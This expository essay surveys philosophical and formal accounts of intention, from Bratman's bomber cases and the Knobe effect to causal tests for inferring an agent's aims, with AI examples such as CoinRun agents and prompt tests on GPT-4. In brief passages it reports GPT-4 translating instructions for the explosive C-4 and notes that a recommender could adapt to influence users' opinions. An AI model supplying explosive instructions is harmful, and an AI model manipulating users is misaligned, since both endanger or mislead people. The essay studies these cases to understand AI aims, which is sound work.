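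Beddor and Goldstein mention a version in which the terrorist drops the same bomb as the other pilot. The two can then have the same prediction map and choose the same action, so the predicted outcome, f(k(f)), is the same for both. We therefore cannot tell from the predicted outcome alone which of them is aiming at the deaths.

Di Nucci argues in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the example doesn't specify enough about what the pilots believe. If they have the same beliefs about what each bombing would achieve, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children. Terror Bomber may seem worse because his choice is unwarranted, in which case the example doesn't support double effect. This is a strong objection to using the case as moral evidence, but the pilots would still have different aims, and Bratman was mainly interested in that psychological difference.

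Bratman also considered an argument that Strategic Bomber does intend the deaths:

1. A careful agent compares complete scenarios, including their bad parts.
2. Strategic Bomber therefore chooses a scenario in which he destroys the plant and kills the children.
3. People intend everything in the scenario they choose.
4. So Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children.

The first two steps fit any choice rule that compares whole predicted outcomes. Bratman rejects the third. All expected consequences matter when someone is choosing, but only some guide what the person does next.

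### Three marks of intention

Bratman identifies three roles that an intention plays after someone has formed it, and the pilots differ in all of them:

- **It sets further problems about means.** Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they will be at school. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill anyone.
- **It rules out conflicting plans.** Suppose each pilot considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would defeat his plan. Strategic Bomber has no such reason to reject it.
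- **It guides adjustment when things go wrong.** If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target. Strategic Bomber still heads for the plant.

A foreseen side effect can also create problems for an agent. Strategic Bomber might prepare for public anger about the children's deaths. But he doesn't have to find a way to cause the deaths, and he has no reason to try again if the children survive.

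The marks concern what each pilot is disposed to do. If nothing unexpected happens, the two pilots in Beddor and Goldstein's version might fly the same route and drop the same kind of bomb at the same moment. An observer could then tell them apart only by asking about their plans or knowing how they would react to a change.

### Cohen and Levesque's logic of commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, developed a formal logic meant to capture Bratman's three roles without making agents intend every side effect they foresee. The logic represents an agent's beliefs by the set of courses of events that could be actual as far as she believes, and her goals by a smaller set chosen from these. She believes whatever is true throughout the larger set, and has as a goal whatever is true throughout the smaller one.

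This alone would make every belief a goal, because anything true throughout the larger set is also true throughout the smaller one. A patient who wants a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt would have pain as a goal. Cohen and Levesque therefore base intention on a stronger notion, the persistent goal. As Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets it out, an agent has a persistent goal that p if:

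- She has the goal that p will become true later.
- She believes that p isn't true now.
- She won't give up the goal before she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

The filling meets all three conditions, but the pain may not. Suppose the patient hears about a new anaesthetic before his appointment and no longer believes the filling will hurt. Pain then drops out of his goals, even though he hasn't felt any and still thinks he might. He therefore never had a persistent goal of being in pain.

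Creel reports that Cohen and Levesque's theory solves the problem of side effects in many cases but, as they admit, not in all. For instance, an agent with a persistent goal that one statement be true must have the same goal for any logically equivalent statement.

The definition also depends on what the agent goes on to do, not on what the agent would do if things changed. If no anaesthetic turns up and the patient's beliefs stay the same, pain remains among his goals until he feels it, so he meets all three conditions for a persistent goal of being in pain, just as he does for the filling. Bratman's marks give a better answer here, because the patient wouldn't look for another way to get hurt if the drilling turned out to be painless.

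### The problem of closeness

Some harms are so close to the means that it seems absurd to call them side effects. In a case discussed by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers behind him will drown unless they blow him out of the way with dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee that he will die. Yet Bentham's definition seems to support them, because the man's death does nothing to clear the exit.

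Jonathan Bennett raised a similar problem for Terror Bomber, who needs the victims only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still work if they hid in a shelter and came out after the war, so one could say that he intends only to make them seem dead.

The excuse is weaker for Terror Bomber than for the explorers. He plans to make the victims seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are still one of his means. The man's death in the cave isn't one of the explorers' means, because the explosion would clear the exit even if he somehow survived.

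Warren Quinn proposed that the doctrine of double effect should instead depend on whether the agent intends to involve the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose, knowing that it will harm them. The explorers intend to involve the man in the cave in this way, and Terror Bomber intends to involve the children. Strategic Bomber doesn't, because the children's presence does nothing to help him destroy the plant. Quinn's proposal gives the expected verdicts without deciding whether the explorers intend the man's death, so it is a better answer to the moral problem than to the question of what they aim at.

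### Intentions as answers to questions

Beddor and Goldstein treat an intention as an answer to the question "What should I do?" The agent's options divide up the possibilities, and she can intend only what corresponds to one option or a combination of them. Carol has four options:

| | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy alcohol** | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| **Don't buy alcohol** | Option 3 | Option 4 |

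Carol intends to drink, which corresponds to options 1 and 3 together, and to buy alcohol, which corresponds to options 1 and 2. "Carol has a hangover" doesn't match any combination of options, because in some possibilities she drinks and feels fine the next day. She is certain that these won't happen, but they still count when we divide up the options. She therefore doesn't intend the hangover, although she is sure she will have one if she drinks.

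On this theory, an agent considering an action must also consider any means to it that she believes is necessary and within her control, but she doesn't have to consider its effects in the same way. Beddor and Goldstein point out that attention is limited, and that thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to get her drink, while thinking about whether to have a hangover doesn't.

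But Carol might think carefully about the hangover before deciding to drink anyway. Beddor and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping only the considered acts that she believes will help to cause what she wants overall. That excludes the hangover, but it relies on much the same distinction that Bentham drew. They offer this as one possible account and don't claim to settle what separates intending from foreseeing. The account also lets the explorers say that they don't intend the man's death, since they don't believe it will help them to escape.

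Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that sets of possibilities are too coarse to represent what people intend. In one of their examples, a clerk has 48 train tickets, one for each hour of the day from each of two platforms. A customer who knows only the train's number asks for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves platform 2 at 13:00. She intends to hand over a ticket for that train, but she doesn't intend to hand over a ticket for a 13:00 departure, because the time is irrelevant to her task. "A ticket for train (2;13)" and "a ticket for the 13:00 from platform 2" are true in exactly the same possibilities, so sets of possibilities can't distinguish them.

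Their logic instead records which decision problems each statement helps to solve. An agent intends something if it is true in every possibility where she does what she intends, and it at least partly solves the problem she is working on. Two statements can therefore be true in the same possibilities without the agent intending both. Agents must still be consistent, and an agent who intends two things separately must also intend them together.

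Khaitovich and Özgün explain some of their examples by what the agent controls. In one, a citizen pays her taxes to avoid punishment, knowing that the monarch always spends the money on ceremonies. They hold that she controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money. This explanation is incomplete, because she could keep her money from funding ceremonies by not paying. They mention accounts on which control also depends on what best explains the result. These accounts fit the example better, because the monarch's customs explain the spending on ceremonies.

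In a logic this fine-grained, the explorers can consistently intend "the man is blown to pieces" without intending "the man dies", even if the two statements are true in exactly the same possibilities. They can also consistently intend both. Which of these holds in a model depends on which statements the modeller counts as solutions to the explorers' problem, so the logic can represent either side of the dispute about closeness but can't resolve it.

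### The Knobe effect

In 2003, Joshua Knobe published an experiment on how people use the word "intentionally". He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both stories, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one, the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, with the predicted results.

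| Story | People who said the chairman did it intentionally |
|---|---|
| He harms the environment | 82% |
| He helps the environment | 23% |

A second experiment replaced the chairman with a lieutenant whose orders move soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. The result was similar: 77% of participants said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, and 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 people and found a slightly larger difference than the original had. The effect is therefore well established, but there is still no settled explanation for it.

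In both stories, the chairman aims at profit, foresees the effect on the environment, and doesn't care about it. Most people's answers don't fit the rule that people do intentionally only what they aim at, which would predict "no" for both stories. They also don't fit the rule that people do intentionally whatever they foresee, which would predict "yes" for both.

Knobe concluded that whether people judge a side effect to be good or bad influences whether they call it intentional. Some critics suggest instead that people say "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman. Edouard Machery proposed that people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a drawback that someone accepts in return for a benefit. In his experiment, a man buying a large drink learns either that it now costs a dollar more or that it comes in a free souvenir cup, and says he doesn't care. Nearly everyone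 said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally. No one does anything wrong in these stories, so blame can't explain the difference. However, paying the extra dollar is a means of getting the drink, so this isn't a clean test of side effects.

In later studies, far fewer people agreed that harming the environment was the chairman's intention, so the experiment doesn't show that people think he was aiming to harm it. The later finding fits Bratman's view that someone can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Beddor and Goldstein note that their bomber resembles the chairman, and leave open whether their theory could help explain the effect. If people judge the two cases alike, many will say that the bomber killed the civilians intentionally but deny that he intended to kill them.

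## Tests that change an action's consequences and watch the choice

Carol would go to another shop if the first were closed, but she wouldn't look for another way to get a hangover if the drink failed to give her one. What people would do if their actions had different results can reveal aims that can't be inferred from what they did. Several researchers have turned this idea into formal tests that change what an action leads to and check whether the agent still chooses it. A simpler use of these tests is to check whether something chooses by prediction at all.

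### Whether a choice depends on predictions

Suppose an investor can put any amount from $0 to $1 into a scheme that pays back the square root of the investment. Investing x dollars brings a net gain of √x − x, which is largest when x is 0.25. She invests $0.25 and gets $0.50 back. But a forgotten standing order for $0.25 would produce the same payments, so we can't tell from past payments whether she is choosing the amount to maximise her gain or the standing order is making them.

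To tell the two apart, we fix the payout at $0.50, however much is invested. If she chose the amount by predicting the payout, she will now invest nothing, because she gets the $0.50 anyway. The standing order will still pay in $0.25.

In the notation, the test replaces the prediction map f with one in which every investment returns $0.50, and checks whether k(f) changes. The test can distinguish a careful planner's rule from one that always returns the same action, even though both have the type (A→B)→A. The test works only if the intervention changes f. If nobody tells the investor about the new terms, only t changes, and she keeps investing $0.25 even though she chooses by prediction.

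### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a general method on this idea. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it as well as a designed plug would, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

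Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens when we change the two probabilities:

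| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows the odds reverses its choice whenever one of the two probabilities switches.

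Kenton and colleagues treat these probabilities as variables too. In their models, every ordinary variable has a mechanism, a further variable that determines how the ordinary one depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for its direction is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes a mechanism on every trial, so that the mouse can learn the new odds. Pushing the mouse to the left on a single trial changes its position but gives it no chance to adapt.

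The method then works as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, vary one, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the one to the other. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, cut the effects that the first variable has on anything further along, and check whether the response continues. The mouse still responds to the cheese's location, because nothing lies beyond getting the cheese. It stops responding to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.
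3. Restore those effects, cut the effects of the second variable instead, and check whether the response stops. If the mouse's direction has no influence on where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location.
4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the first variable a goal and the second a decision. Goals and decisions that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

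By this test, the cheese is the mouse's goal, the mouse's direction is its decision, and its position is only a means. The finished diagram also has an arrow from the link between position and cheese to the mouse's decision rule. This resembles Garrabrant's causal reading of (A→B)→A, which is harmless here because the mouse has learned about the link from earlier trials.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct diagram, but only under demanding assumptions, including that every agent maximises its expected utility after every change. A mouse that is content with any chance of cheese above 25% could choose to go right in all four rows of the table. The experiment would then fail to identify the mouse as an agent, even though the mouse compares predictions with a threshold. Under weaker assumptions, the method can also report decisions where there are none. The experimenter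 must always include something that matters to the agent and change it in a way the agent can learn about.

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but in general the trained policy doesn't, because it has stopped learning. This is a sensible account of where a thermostat's apparent purpose comes from, but it means we have to decide how much of a system's history to include before we can apply the test.

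The number of agents this test finds can depend on how detailed the model is. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in this system, because the actor doesn't respond if we change what the actions lead to while holding the critic fixed. A coarser model of the same system, which leaves out the critic's predictions, contains a single agent that tries to influence the reward. They regard both models as accurate, so there may be no single answer to whether the part that predicts and the part that chooses are one agent.

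Kenton and colleagues used the method to check a safety argument. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually train such models on past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which Everitt's original diagram didn't show.

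### Guaranteeing an outcome to see whether the agent still acts

The mouse experiment separates goals from means by cutting the links between them. A more direct way to find out what an action is for is to guarantee one of its outcomes and ask whether the agent would still bother to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make this precise with causal models. In their definition, an agent who performs action a intends to affect a set of variables if two conditions hold:

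- If we fix those variables at the values a would give them, some alternative action becomes at least as good as a.
- No smaller set of variables has this effect.

The first condition can be written as:

EU(a) ≤ EU(alternative, with the variables fixed as a would set them)

The probabilities and utilities are the agent's own. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Suppose Rufus's death adds 100 to Louis's utility and planting the bomb subtracts 1, so planting it yields 99 and doing nothing yields 0. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would yield 100 and Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If Sibella were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would still yield 0 and he would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

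Now suppose each death is worth 50. Guaranteeing either death alone raises the value of doing nothing only to 50, so testing one death at a time would imply that Louis intends neither. Guaranteeing both raises it to 100, so he intends both. In the original case, Rufus's death is enough by itself, so the condition about smaller sets excludes Sibella's death from what Louis intends.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a step to identify which value of a variable the agent intends. The intended value must be the best of those the agent thinks the action might produce. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, and survival is the better result, so the surgeon doesn't intend the patient's death even if the operation causes it.

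The definition also works for the basketball player. She would have no reason to throw if throwing could not change the result, and scoring is the better result. Scoring is therefore her aim, even though she expects to miss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" sounds more natural than "intends" for an unlikely outcome, such as winning the lottery.

The answer can depend on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, Daniel chooses a charitable programme. Each school or clinic he supports is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1.

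| Option | Schools | Clinics | Utility | Utility with 5 schools guaranteed | Utility with 4 clinics guaranteed | Utility with both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Daniel picks programme 1. If we compare it with both alternatives, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make programme 2 better, so he intends to affect only the schools. If we compare it only with doing nothing, we have to guarantee both the schools and the clinics to make doing nothing better, so he intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second result and let the modeller choose the alternatives. Why Daniel chose this programme over the other and why he gave at all are different questions about his reasons, so the modeller's choice is less arbitrary than it looks.

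### The 2024 definition and its two refinements

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the step that picks the best value. In their example, an algorithm recommends a comedy, a drama or an addictive show. The user watches any show that is addictive or matches their taste. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest reward, but the recommendation doesn't affect whether this happens.

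Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, because it intends to affect the user's behaviour and falling asleep is the best behaviour it thinks possible. Yet it cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. The definition also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend the user to stay awake and watch, although that is the reason for its recommendation.

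Ward and colleagues instead define what it means to intend to cause a particular outcome. They start from the idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good as the one it chose, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the fire costs him 20.

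| Bob's situation | Utility |
|---|---|
| He starts the fire | 80 |
| He doesn't start the fire | 0 |
| He doesn't, but gets the insurance money anyway | 100 |
| He doesn't, but Alice's car is destroyed anyway | 0 |

He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed, but he would have as much reason as before if the car's destruction were guaranteed. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

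The definition needs refining for people who act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so no single benefit would persuade her to give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Donating yields 7, and keeping the money with one benefit guaranteed yields only 4, so she would still donate and the simple definition finds no intended outcome. The refined definition counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test, provided that no smaller part of the set passes. With any two benefits guaranteed, keeping the money yields 8, so Alice would keep it, and all three benefits count as intended. Joining the mailing list doesn't count, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it.

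This refinement has the odd consequence that Alice intends each benefit, and each pair, but not all three together. Any two benefits are enough, so all three aren't a smallest set. The same happens whenever her reasons add up and no single reason outweighs the action's drawbacks. It can't happen in Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, where an agent who intends two things separately must also intend them together.

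The last refinement excludes results that happen by chance. A spy who knows where the mines are sends signals to lead enemy submarines into them. The mines may be to the east or the west, so the spy intends a submarine to go east only in situations where the mines are there. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits a mine anyway. The spy didn't intentionally cause that. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of situations, as well as outcomes, that passes the test. This set leaves out situations in which the signal fails, because guaranteeing the result there doesn't affect the spy's choice.

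With both refinements, the main condition is:

EU(policy) ≤ EU(alternative policy, with the chosen outcomes fixed, in the chosen situations, as the first policy would make them)

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The outcome must also lie on a causal path from the decision to something the agent values. The algorithm now counts as intending the user to watch when its recommendation causes the user to do so, but not as intending the user to fall asleep.

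### Backup plans, double rewards and accidents

In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith's drink. Jones doesn't know that Black also wants Smith dead, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't used the poison. Smith would have died either way, but Jones believes that Smith will live unless poisoned. Both definitions rely on Jones's beliefs, so he intends the death under both.

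It is harder to say what Jones intends if he knows about Black and is sure that Black would succeed. Suppose that Jones gains 10 from Smith's death and loses 1 whether Smith is poisoned or shot. He then gets 9 whether or not he uses the poison. Not using it is already just as good without guaranteeing any outcome, so he intends no outcome under either definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that Jones intends to kill Smith even when he is certain that Black would succeed, but their definition doesn't support this if he is indifferent between the two methods.

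If shooting lowers Jones's utility by 2, he prefers poison, which gives him 9, to shooting, which gives him 8. He would still choose poison if Smith's death were guaranteed, because Black would otherwise make him shoot. He would also choose it if the only guarantee were that he wouldn't have to shoot, because Smith would otherwise live. If both were guaranteed, Jones would get 10 without using poison, so he intends both that Smith dies and that he doesn't have to shoot.

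This last version is a counterexample to one of the results in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Ward and colleagues conclude from their theorem about causes that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. Smith dies whatever Jones does, yet by their definition Jones intentionally causes his death. The conclusion doesn't follow because, on the account of causation they use, an action can cause something that a backup would otherwise have caused. The case doesn't contradict the theorem itself, since poisoning Smith still causes his death.

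A different problem arises when an action brings more than one reward. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each and studying itself at −1, so studying yields 19. If she were certain of the job either way, not studying would yield only 10, so she would still study. If she were certain of the grades, she would get the job too, and not studying would yield 20, so she wouldn't study. The grades pass the test by themselves, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. This seems wrong, because the job alone would be reason enough to study.

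They solve the problem by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The smallest set that passes then includes the job and the sense of accomplishment, so she intends both. But this makes her intentions depend on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes. The same difficulty arises with the explorers in the cave, who intend only "blown out of the way" if it and "dead" are separate variables, but intend the man's death if a single variable covers both.

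Accidents show why the definitions have to use the agent's beliefs. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. If we applied the test to the true causal model, we would conclude that Louis intended the death, because he would have nothing to gain from hitting the pedestrian if his uncle were certain to die anyway.

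In Louis's own model, however, the pedestrian is a stranger. Running him over brings Louis no closer to his goal, and avoiding him is already the better option, so Louis intends nothing by it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that Louis didn't even intend to run the man over, since he would have preferred not to.

### Inferring aims from behaviour

An agent's beliefs and values are hard to determine, especially an AI system's. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second form of their definition that uses only behaviour. It represents the agent as a function that takes any change to the environment and returns the policy the agent would then adopt. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. As in the first form, the definition requires finding the smallest sets of outcomes and situations.

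They prove that this form agrees with the subjective one, based on beliefs and utilities, under two conditions. The agent must adopt the best policy after every change, and must depart from its default policy only for a strictly higher utility. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Guaranteeing the outcomes that the agent's current policy would produce anyway doesn't change that policy's expected utility.
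2. If the agent then switches to another policy, that policy must be at least as good. This is the subjective condition.
3. In the other direction, suppose another policy becomes at least as good. If it is better, the agent switches because it always adopts the best policy. If the two are equal, the agent has nothing to gain by departing from its default, so it goes back to it.

An agent can meet the first condition only if it knows how each change affects the results of its actions. Louis doesn't meet it, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, without the two conditions, almost anything that responds to change can count as having intentions under the behavioural form.

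A behavioural test of intention has been applied to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers had trained one AI system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the system still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't enough to explain its policy. Another system, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it. By the behavioural test, only this second system intended to get the coin. Both systems could collect coins in the original levels, so success there couldn't distinguish them.

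Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They changed the prompt so that an outcome had already happened, and checked whether the reply changed in meaning:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin.
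- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but went on when the user mentioned an apple.
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

The test suggests that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help and to make the user say "banana". But applied the same way to the last example, it implies that GPT-4 intended the user to know how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and any sentence that tells a model an outcome is certain can also change how the model interprets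 the request. This is a serious weakness of testing through prompts. These were also single exchanges with a model now several generations old, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of what language models intend.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes that a policy is evidence of intent to bring about a result if no other available policy would make that result more likely. This is easier to check, but it doesn't separate aims from side effects. If Bob's fire is certain to bring the insurance money and to destroy Alice's car, the test counts it as evidence that he intended both.

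*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that systems might meet a legal definition of intention even if they learn which actions bring rewards without modelling what those actions lead to. The definition requires an agent to want an outcome, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper concedes that applying it to these systems may stretch the word "belief". It also quotes a simpler test, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. By that test, Bob has failed if the insurer doesn't pay, but not if Alice's car survives.

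*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the 2024 definition but applies it to a system's design. Under this version, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. That reason is easier to establish than a trained model's aim, but it is mainly evidence about the designers. A system can end up with a different aim from the one its designers intended, as the first CoinRun system did.

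### Detecting intentions in data

The tests so far compare what an agent does before and after a change. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, set out to infer intentions from a causal model and the correlations in data. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, develop this into "structural final models", which they use to detect that an agent has acted and to discover what it was aiming at.

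The first example is a house where the weather and the heater both affect the temperature. The causal model has no link between the weather and the heater. But in the data, the heater is on whenever the weather is cold and off whenever it is warm, and the room is always warm. Either the causal model is missing a link, or someone is controlling the heater.

A structural final model contains two copies of the causal model, with the same weather in both. One copy represents what would happen if nobody intervened, and the other what the agent brings about. The agent sets the heater in the second copy according to the temperature in the first, turning it on if the room would otherwise be cold. This explains why the heater follows the weather without a direct link between them. It also means the agent responds to a prediction of what the temperature would be if she did nothing.

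Compagno and Zennaro simulated this with 10,000 data points. Without an agent, the heater was on at random half the time and had no connection with the weather. With an agent, a standard statistical test found a connection. Working through their equations gives four equally likely cases:

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | Heater set by the agent | Room with the agent |
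|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Off | Cold | On | Warm |
| Cold | On | Warm | Off | Cold |
| Warm | Off | Warm | Off | Warm |
| Warm | On | Hot | Off | Warm |

The simulated agent controls the temperature poorly. In the second case, it turns the heater off because the room would have been warm, but only the heater would have made it warm. The room is cold a quarter of the time, exactly as often as without the agent. The statistical test still detects the agent because it checks for a connection between the heater and the weather, regardless of whether the agent succeeds. Compagno and Zennaro deliberately allow for agents that act irrationally.

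The test misses an agent who does exactly what the system would have done anyway, because that agent leaves no trace in the data. It would also count an ordinary thermostat as an agent, unless the causal model already included it, because a thermostat would produce the same connection between weather and heater. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat considered without its designers is not an agent.

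The second example is about why people smoke. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs, so observing smokers doesn't show which effect they are after. Compagno and Zennaro propose removing each effect in turn. If people smoke for pleasure, they should carry on when smoking no longer produces tar, but stop when it no longer produces pleasure. In their simulation, removing the tar didn't change how often the agent smoked, but removing the pleasure did. Their equations imply that the agent went from smoking about 60% of the time to never smoking.

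However, the simulated agent responds to pleasure without aiming at it. Its rule is to smoke if its pleasure would be above a certain level without its intervention. If we guaranteed a high level of pleasure, it would smoke all the time, whereas someone who smoked only for the pleasure would have no further reason to. Guaranteeing an outcome and removing it are therefore both worth trying, and the direction of any change in behaviour matters as well as whether there is one.

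### When the agent is wrong about the world

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure (which variables affect which) and that background conditions stay much the same while the agent acts. For example, the weather doesn't warm the room before anyone reaches the heater. The first assumption is reasonable for a heater. An agent without that knowledge might misjudge the temperature and turn the heater on when the room would have been warm anyway, and an observer could mistake the error for an unusual aim.

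Their definition also requires the goal to be a real effect of the action. Suppose someone drinks herbal tea to cure a cold, and the tea does nothing. In the true causal model, no path leads from the tea to recovery, so a structural final model can't represent recovery as her goal. An experiment could still reveal this goal, because she would stop drinking the tea if something else cured her. The subjective definition of Ward and colleagues also counts recovery as her goal, because her own model contains a path from the tea to recovery.

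An observer can make the opposite mistake when an agent doesn't know about a guarantee. If Bob's insurer is going to pay him whatever happens, but he doesn't know that, he will still burn down his garage. An observer who knew about the guarantee but not about Bob's ignorance would wrongly conclude that he wasn't after the money.

For more complicated systems, Compagno and Zennaro recommend taking account of what the agent knows and believes, citing Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition already does this to some extent, since it gives the agent a probability for each of several causal models, none of which has to be correct. To use it, we have to guarantee the outcome in the models the agent believes in. With Bob, that means telling him the insurer will pay and making sure he believes it before we watch what he does.

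## How the realised outcome departs from the predicted one

Bob didn't know that his insurer would pay him anyway. He expected a utility of 80 from the fire and got 80, but he would have had 100 if he had left the garage alone. His mistake left him 20 worse off, even though his prediction for the action he took was exactly right.

Bob's disappointment is therefore zero and his regret is 20. If v(x) is the value of an outcome x to the agent, the two quantities are:

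disappointment = v(f(k(f))) − v(t(k(f)))

regret = (highest v(t(a)) of any available action a) − v(t(k(f)))

For the commuter, the value of a journey is minus its length in minutes. The table gives her original case and a variation in which the train is as fast as she predicted but the bus is much faster.

| | Predicted time | True time, original case | True time, variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train (chosen) | 25 | 45 | 25 |
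| Bus | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **Disappointment** | | 20 | 0 |
| **Regret** | | 15 | 15 |

In both cases she would have saved 15 minutes by taking the bus. In the original case she can see from her watch that something went wrong, but in the variation she arrives exactly when she expected to. Disappointment can also be negative. If the train had taken only 20 minutes in the variation, she would have arrived five minutes earlier than she expected, but the trip would still have taken 10 minutes longer than by bus. Regret can't be negative, because no action does better than the best one.

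Here both words refer to differences in value, not feelings. The feelings matter in regret theory, an account of choice that economists developed in 1982. According to *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the theory holds that people compare the outcome they expect from an option with the outcome they would give up. Someone who expects to regret not buying a stock if its price rises has a reason to buy it.

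### How much small errors can cost

Suppose that outcomes are values, that every prediction is within some amount e of the truth, and that the agent picks the action with the highest predicted value. Let a be the action it picks and b the action that is in fact best. Its disappointment is f(a) − t(a), which is at most e. Its regret is t(b) − t(a), and we can limit that in three steps:

1. t(b) ≤ f(b) + e, because the prediction for b is within e of the truth.
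2. f(b) ≤ f(a), because the agent preferred a.
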